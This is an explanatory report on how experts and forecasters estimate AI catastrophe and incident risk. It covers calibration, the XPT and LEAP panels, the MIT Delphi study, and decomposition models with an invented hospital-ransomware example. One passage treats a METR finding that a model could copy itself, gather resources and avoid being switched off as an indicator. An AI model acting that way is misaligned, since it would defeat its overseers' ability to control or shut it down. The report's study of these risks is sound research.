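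A forecaster can pass the check on frequency and fail the one on severity, or the reverse. One who gives every outcome above the threshold t twice its correct probability describes severity correctly but overstates how often extreme outcomes occur. Another may get the overall frequency of extreme outcomes right but expect them in the wrong cases, and so underestimate the damage when they occur.

Allen and colleagues apply the method to European rainfall, which suits it because the records include many very wet days. An analyst of AI incidents would have to set the threshold t low enough for a fair number of incidents to exceed it, and the result would not show whether the forecasts were right about incidents a thousand times worse.

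### How people handle small probabilities

The best evidence that people can be well calibrated comes from a forecasting competition that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training in probability roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone.

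Few of these questions were about rare events, because IARPA avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. Moore and colleagues also measured calibration only for each forecaster's most likely outcome, so small probabilities appear only indirectly, as the chance left for all other outcomes. Forecasters set that chance too low. Another outcome occurred 10% of the time when they were 95% confident, and 16% of the time when they claimed certainty. IARPA's
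 choice of hard questions probably explains part of this error.

According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The IARPA forecasts seem to show the first error, and surveys about extinction may show the second.

### The public's two answers

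The largest set of forecasts about extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats, with deadlines ranging from 2024 to 2100. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024, and also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say.

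According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

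The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave medians of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. They then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. Respondents saw ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the earlier medians.

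The change of format does not show which answer is closer to the truth, or even to what people believed. The second survey introduced the odds and the examples together, so its results do not show the effect of each. In a further test, the organisers removed the lowest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

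Other surveys have produced unstable answers. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several studies from 2017 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found a US median of 5% for this century. Its respondents thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the very highest priority. Some may have used 5% to mean "unlikely" rather than a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies.

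It is unclear how much this affects experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet run the test on experts or superforecasters. An Institute employee, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. One reader answered that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter. The public's median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000. A thousandth of that is a factor of 600, which would still cut an expert's 3% to 0.005%.

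Researchers can find out which question format gives more accurate answers by asking about rare events with known rates. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger recalled. The low-probability example raised her estimate and made it more accurate, though one person's answer proves little. Early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with only a few hundred people, suggested that some formats work better than others. Such tests can show how to ask about small probabilities, but not whether people who estimate sting deaths well know anything about AI.

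Morris notes that some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as though it were the higher one. A reader objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round. If so, this policy would further inflate estimates that already tend to be too high.

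### The record on AI

Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that came true. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

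| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. However, language models improving faster than expected could explain all four. In that case the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

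The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster progress in technology generally.

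Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters still did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen, on which assuming no change scores well. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

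Forecasts in newer surveys can be checked sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people forecast one year of AI progress. The survey was meant to help track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, capabilities surge, and a range of risks to humanity follow. Yearly forecasts of capabilities can show whether the surge is on schedule, but they don't test the forecasts of harm.

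### From capabilities to harm

A dangerous AI system has to exist before it can cause harm, so forecasters who underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025 probably also expected the dangers too late. A forecaster who thought such systems would arrive in 2060 has reason to choose an earlier date and to raise the probability of harm before 2050.

How much harm a capable system would do is a separate question. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It reported that the concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, while the sceptics gave it 0.12%. Yet the concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their disagreement about this century's risk must come mostly from what they expect such systems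 to do, how quickly harm would follow, and how well societies would respond, and test scores provide little evidence about any of these.

The XPT data also don't show which side is more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. One reader of the tournament's announcement noted that a few forecasting groups with strong records give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny. With 38 resolved questions, many slow-moving or about events that never came close to happening, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

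Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the XPT that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Researchers have looked for other things to check in the meantime.

### Milder incidents

Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so forecasts of them can be scored within a few years. If a panel predicts that 20 AI incidents will each cost over $100 million next year, it will soon learn whether it was roughly right. Extending the result to larger incidents is difficult.

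Suppose that 20 such incidents do happen, and that the number of incidents above a given cost is proportional to that cost raised to the power −a. If a is 1, incidents above ten times a given cost are a tenth as common, and incidents above $100 billion happen about once in 50 years. Twenty incidents are too few to estimate a precisely. They would be consistent with values from about 0.6 to 1.4, so incidents above $100 billion could happen anywhere from about once in three years to about once in 800 years.

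Even a long record of small incidents would help check estimates for large ones only if both have similar causes. Losses from AI-assisted fraud might help estimate the probability of much larger frauds, but they would be almost no help in estimating the chance of developers losing control of an AI system. A panel that forecasts milder incidents well mainly shows that it understands how today's systems fail and how often people report the failures.

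### Early indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change the long-term estimate. In a conditional tree, experts start with a distant outcome, name nearer events that would make it more or less likely, and estimate the outcome's probability if each event happens and if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute published a case study of this method for AI risk in August 2024.

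An indicator is useful only if the two sides expect different results or would draw different conclusions from them. Many of the XPT's short-term questions did not meet this standard, because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried largely agreed on 45 of them. As Morris points out, if both sides expect the same results in 2030, those results will not show who is right about 2100.

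The 22 people in the 2023 project searched for better indicators. One was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

The rest of their position follows by arithmetic. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

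0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

So x, the sceptics' estimate if METR reaches no such conclusion, is about 0.091%. They would change their minds greatly if METR did reach it, which they considered very unlikely, and hardly at all otherwise. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best indicator the project found was expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25.

Observers can use indicators to check the short-term forecasts and see whether people change their estimates as they said they would. The 1% estimate after a warning from METR remains untested, because only the outcome by 2100 would be evidence for or against it.

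### Coherence

Organisers can also test whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, without waiting for any outcome. The Manifold prices that implied an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths was more likely than one with at least 1,000 would fail such a test. Morris proposed testing whether skilled forecasters can estimate very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and asking them to compare a risk with a known one such as lightning.

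Breaking an event into steps gives a stricter test. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance. They can think of only one route to it, which has four steps, and they give those steps chances of 50%, 20%, 5% and 2%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.01%, a hundredth of the original answer. The forecaster has to change something, but the contradiction doesn't show what. The 1% may have been a careless way of saying "unlikely", or the forecaster may have missed other routes or underestimated how much one step makes the next more likely.

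Passing these tests is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because two people can hold perfectly consistent beliefs while one estimates 20% and the other 0.12%. The tests are most useful for finding respondents who cannot work with small numbers at all. An organiser could then question those respondents' answers or give them less weight.

Morris also suggested testing forecasters on simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probability of a disaster because they built the simulation. The organisers could run these simulations thousands of times and test accuracy as well as consistency. But the tests would measure how well forecasters reason from the rules and evidence they are given, and much of the dispute about AI is over which rules apply.

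### Predicting another panel

In the last approach, each forecaster predicts what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and earns more the closer the prediction is to that group's answer. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, doing the same is a sensible strategy. Organisers can score the predictions as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for the outcome, even for a question about 2100.

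In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Perhaps people who judge other forecasters well also judge risks well. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with typical views predict others more accurately. The strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-term forecasts, which fits this explanation.

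The method cannot detect an error that both panels share. If a percentage format leads everyone to give 2% for a risk that is really one in a million, each panel will correctly predict the other's 2% and earn a high score. Organisers also have to keep predictions of other people's answers separate from beliefs about the event, because someone who expects 30% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" does not necessarily think rapid progress is 30% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a three-year panel of AI experts, was revised after a reader found an error involving a question of this kind.

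## What have expert panels said about AI incidents, and do the numbers agree?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but anyone can set one panel's numbers beside another's and ask whether both could be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in waves. The panel includes AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered deaths, damage, cybercrime and authoritarian rule. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on Wave 10, which covered the benefits of AI.

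The MIT Delphi study looked only five years ahead but covered many more kinds of harm. From September to November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks many more people a simpler question. It asks how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The question has no deadline. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

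| Panel and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
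| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, September–November 2025 | 272 experts, 34–163 per risk | Catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks; highest 21.5% |
| LEAP wave 9, May–June 2026 | Experts, superforecasters, public | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
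| LEAP wave 9, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.08%, 1%, 2% if AI progress is slow; 1%, 5%, 10% if it is rapid |

When LEAP forecasters explained how the smaller event might happen, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI.

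Experts' estimates for the larger event depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The median expert also attributes about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid.

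These conditional forecasts fit the Institute's unconditional ones, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Suppose that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and that an expert gave rapid progress a probability w. The 2050 figures would then require

5% × w + 1% × (1 − w) = 2%

so w is 25%. The 2030 figures give 24%. LEAP also has a scenario of moderate progress, so the real probability of rapid progress may be lower, but the close match between the two dates suggests that the Institute's experts are at least consistent with themselves.

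The AI Impacts median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this could reflect a small change in opinion. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give probabilities as round numbers, so a median can jump when a few of them move from one round number to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of 1,489 respondents across three versions of the question answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%.

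Wording also matters in that survey. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. The definitions in the two questions differ slightly, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a 56-year gap.

None of the extinction figures contradicts LEAP's. LEAP's figure excludes a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies, but the AI Impacts figure includes it, even if it happens after 2100.

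### Fifteen percent against eighty-five

LEAP and the Delphi study are easier to compare because both cover the years up to about 2030. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller event by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of the event by 2031. For superforecasters, the result is about 17%.

This is an approximation, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. For example, three experts might give the event a 90%, 62% and 20% chance of happening by 2050, and a 10%, 25% and 60% chance of happening early if it does. The medians, 62% and 25%, multiply to 15.5%, but the experts' own products are 9%, 15.5% and 12%, with a median of 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording might also mean that one in four is the overall chance by 2031, in which case LEAP's figure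 would be 25%.

The Delphi experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Even this result is somewhat low. Saeri and colleagues published higher figures for the five most severe risks, and all 24 risks were above 5%. Using those five figures, 10% for thirteen others and 5% for the remaining six raises the result to about 93%.

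The gap between the two percentages is stranger than it first appears, because the death threshold is more than a million for the Delphi catastrophe and 50 for LEAP's event. The Delphi catastrophe should therefore be the less likely of the two.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. LEAP's estimate for a similar date is less than half as high, even though its thresholds are lower and nearly every event that met the Metaculus criteria would also meet them. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for a 40% forecast allows anything from 4% to 100%.

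### One catastrophe under several headings

The 85% figure assumes that the Delphi risks are independent, and they are not. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other headings describe causes of harm more than kinds of harm. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers racing each other and releasing unsafe systems, so a catastrophe under that heading would almost always also belong under another.

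A shared cause can have the same effect even if the definitions don't overlap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safety efforts break down across the industry. If they do, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, none of them can. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, as in the Delphi study, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%, because none can happen unless safety efforts break down.

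The study supports this explanation in a footnote, where Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 figures. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

However, overlap alone cannot bring the Delphi figure down to LEAP's. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which is 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The Delphi answers therefore imply at least about a 21% chance of a catastrophe, while LEAP's figure is about 15% for an incident that could be 20,000 times less deadly.

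### Catastrophes without deaths

Much of the remaining difference may come from the definition. LEAP counted only deaths and damage, while the Delphi severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, human rights, democratic norms and the environment. The scale's top level includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, but also "global democratic collapse", a total surveillance state and the worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, told experts to use the highest level that any of the harms reached.

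An expert could therefore have expected no mass deaths and still have given "power centralisation" a high chance of catastrophe. The estimate was 18% for that risk and 12.8% for false information. The experts distributed points over levels of severity without recording which harm they had in mind, so nobody can separate deaths from other harms in their estimates. The definitions differ, but we can't tell from the documents how much of the gap this explains.

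News reports often left out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", though it gave the broader definition further down. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, but the experts gave 18 separate estimates and no overall one.

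A less obvious difference is how financial losses are counted. LEAP asked about a single event that does $100 billion of damage. Delphi panelists estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk over five years, and could reasonably have added up many smaller losses. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025, and five years at that level would come to about $105 billion. LEAP's median expert expects reported losses to grow even if AI progress is slow, from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031, which would mean roughly $170 billion from 2026 through 2030.

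AI is responsible for only part of that, and the share is unknown. But Saeri and colleagues ran into the same problem in pilot tests. They first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose a category that didn't fit.

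The definition of catastrophe matters for any threshold. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite American guidelines for dams, which mainly concern floods that kill people. A 10% chance of such a flood would clearly be intolerable, but it is less clear what those guidelines imply for a 10% chance of something that may be a million deaths, a severe recession or a global loss of privacy.

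### What the experts assumed about safeguards

The headline Delphi figures assume "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. LEAP set no such condition for its smaller event, so its forecasters could allow for new laws and greater caution by companies.

The Delphi study measured how much this assumption matters by asking the experts to answer again, this time assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

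With safeguards, the lowest probability that at least one of the risks occurs, consistent with the Delphi answers, is 12%, just below LEAP's 15%. If the risks were independent, it would still be about 80%. The comparison is rough because the study described the safeguards only briefly, and different experts may have imagined different policies. Still, safeguards are one of the few explanations for which the study gives a number.

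### Averages and answer boxes

LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards. In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean was over three times the median in 2023 and nearly twice the median in 2024. If the Delphi answers on dangerous capabilities were similarly skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7% to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and such disagreement can make the mean differ from the median. Their data are public, so anyone could calculate the medians and settle this point. A fair comparison would use either means or medians for both sets of estimates.

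The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. In psychological experiments, people who spread probability over a list of categories tend to make the shares too equal, and equal shares here would be 20 points each. An expert who believed catastrophe had a 2% chance, but moved a quarter of the way towards an equal share, would enter 6.5%. LEAP's forecasters instead gave a probability for a defined event.

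The clearest sign of such an effect is the figure for AI welfare, the risk that AI systems themselves are harmed. Like the other 23 risks, it came out above 5% for catastrophe. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement about the risk, so at least some of the points on the scale did not represent beliefs about catastrophe. The format can't explain all the results, because the experts rated the risks differently, and the highest figures are about four times the lowest possible ones. A fair test would give the same risk to two random halves of a panel, one with the five boxes and one with a direct question.

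Asking about risks one at a time could have added to this. People often give a larger total when they judge the parts of an event separately than when they judge it whole, because each part makes them think of a specific way the event could happen. The Delphi experts judged each risk separately and did not have to check whether their answers were consistent with each other, while LEAP asked about an AI-driven event from any source. This explanation is plausible, but neither study directly supports it because neither panel answered in both formats.

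### Who was on the panels

People who care about AI risk are more likely to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their experts rated only their own specialities, which may be the areas that concern them most. The team could track two of its recruitment channels, direct invitations and nominations by colleagues. Of the 826 people invited through these channels, 163 completed the survey. Most of the other 109 respondents presumably came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. AI Impacts recruited more widely, writing to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, but only about 10% replied.

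People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk may give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average of 50.5% beforehand on a question adapted from AI Impacts, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience also answered at least two years later, gave ranges instead of exact numbers, and saw slightly different wording.

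Both panels included few people from the leading AI companies. Only nine of the Delphi experts worked for one, and AI Impacts believes its survey under-represents them because those companies now publish less. Interviews with some insiders do not make up for this. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed current and former employees of three leading companies, and one interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative.

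Recruitment is a weaker explanation for the gap between LEAP and the Delphi study than it first seems, though, because LEAP's experts also work on AI. In addition, LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, 70% against 62%, although in 2022 superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction. In 2022 college graduates thought extinction caused by AI about five times as likely as superforecasters did, but in LEAP the public thought the smaller event half as likely. How worried a group looks depends on the severity of the event, so a label such as "pessimistic" cannot explain its answers to both.

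The Delphi study gives another reason for doubt. The experts rated the severity of risks in their own specialities, and all of them also chose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth in the severity ratings by people who claimed expertise in it. At least for that risk, the specialists were not more worried than the experts overall.

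The documents support overlap, the broader definition and the assumption about safeguards as explanations for the gap, and the effect of using means could be checked from the published data. Together these four could explain the whole gap, but some real disagreement may remain, because complete overlap is an extreme assumption. The simplest way to find out would be to ask both panels for the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths from any source by 2030, with the same assumption about safeguards, and to report the median.

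## How are specific AI harms estimated, and can language models replace the panel?

A panel asked about AI catastrophe from any source has to weigh cyberattacks, epidemics and a loss of control in a single answer. Analysts can instead take one kind of harm, split it into steps and ask experts about each one. This is known in risk analysis as decomposition, and the Reactor Safety Study used it for nuclear accidents in 1975. Decomposition helps because people often know more about the parts than the whole. A security specialist who has no idea how much damage AI will do next year may know quite well how often criminals get past a hospital's defences.

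Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted decomposition to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They tested their method mainly on cyberattacks but also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for harms that build up gradually across society, such as job losses.

### From an AI capability to a yearly loss

The method has six steps:

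1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor as it would be without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.
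5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the yearly loss.

Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types, which gave 560 possibilities. They kept the plausible ones that had been common in the past or that AI was likely to make easier. This favours familiar attacks and could miss something like an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. They consider this limitation acceptable for forecasts of the next twelve months.

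To check the estimates without using AI, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one scenario.

In the fifth step, each expert sees a benchmark task and imagines an AI system that solves it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at harder tasks. The expert then estimates, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that system would develop a certain kind of malware. Experts repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, following the IDEA protocol, and the analyst draws a curve through the answers. When a new AI system comes out, the analyst can use its benchmark score to read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

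In the final step, a computer draws one value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the loss and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the loss is to exceed any given amount.

### A worked cyber example

In this invented example, criminals attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
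| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of then spreading unnoticed | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then locking data and backups | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 216 | 5.4 |
| Expected damage per year | $80 million | $540 million | 6.75 |

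An attack succeeds only if all three middle steps succeed, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Without AI, the chance of success is 20% × 50% × 40%, or 4%, so 1,000 attempts lead to 40 successes. If attackers can complete a step in more than one way, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one way works. Suppose criminals can get into the network by fooling an employee, which works 12% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 9% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20%.

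AI raises no factor by more than 60%, but the expected damage rises almost sevenfold. This can't be seen from a benchmark score alone. The breakdown can also be used to estimate how much a defence would reduce the expected damage. If better email filters brought the chance of getting into the network back from 30% to 20%, the expected damage would fall by a third, to $360 million.

### How errors multiply

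Errors in the factors also multiply. If the true value of each of the six factors with AI were 1.5 times its estimate, the true damage would be about 11 times the estimate (1.5⁶), or $6.2 billion instead of $540 million.

Independent errors would partly cancel. If each estimate were equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, the result would typically be off by a factor of 1.5^√6, or about 2.7. Splitting a harm into more steps makes each step easier to judge, but it adds more errors to multiply and more chances to overlook a route. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that standard models include a term for routes nobody thought of, and that they set this term to zero in their own model for simplicity.

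The errors are unlikely to be independent. If every expert wrongly assumes that a system good at practice hacking puzzles is equally good against a defended hospital, all the estimates for attacks that use AI will be too high. Murray and colleagues preserve some of the links between errors by taking all the factors in each simulated year from the same expert, so an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot contributes a scenario that is bad on every factor. This method can't correct a mistaken assumption that the whole panel shares.

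The factors can also be correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very useful to attackers. If it is, they make 3,000 attempts a year and 12% succeed; otherwise they make 1,000 attempts and 4% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 a year. An analyst who averages the two factors separately gets 2,000 attempts with an 8% success rate, or 160 successful attacks. The published method leaves out this correlation, although the paper that presents it predicts that more groups would attack if attacks succeeded more often.

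Experts estimate the average damage per attack, which is a larger problem for a trigger based on severe incidents. An average of $2.5 million could mean that every attack costs about that much, or that nearly all attacks cost $2 million and one in 10,000 costs $5 billion. In the second case, 216 successful attacks a year would produce a $5 billion loss about every 46 years. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

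### The biorisk study

Decomposition is harder for biological attacks because there are few past cases. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* nevertheless uses the results of capability tests to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares this estimate with those of six subject experts and five superforecasters.

A shorter method is to ask forecasters directly for the final risk under different assumptions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

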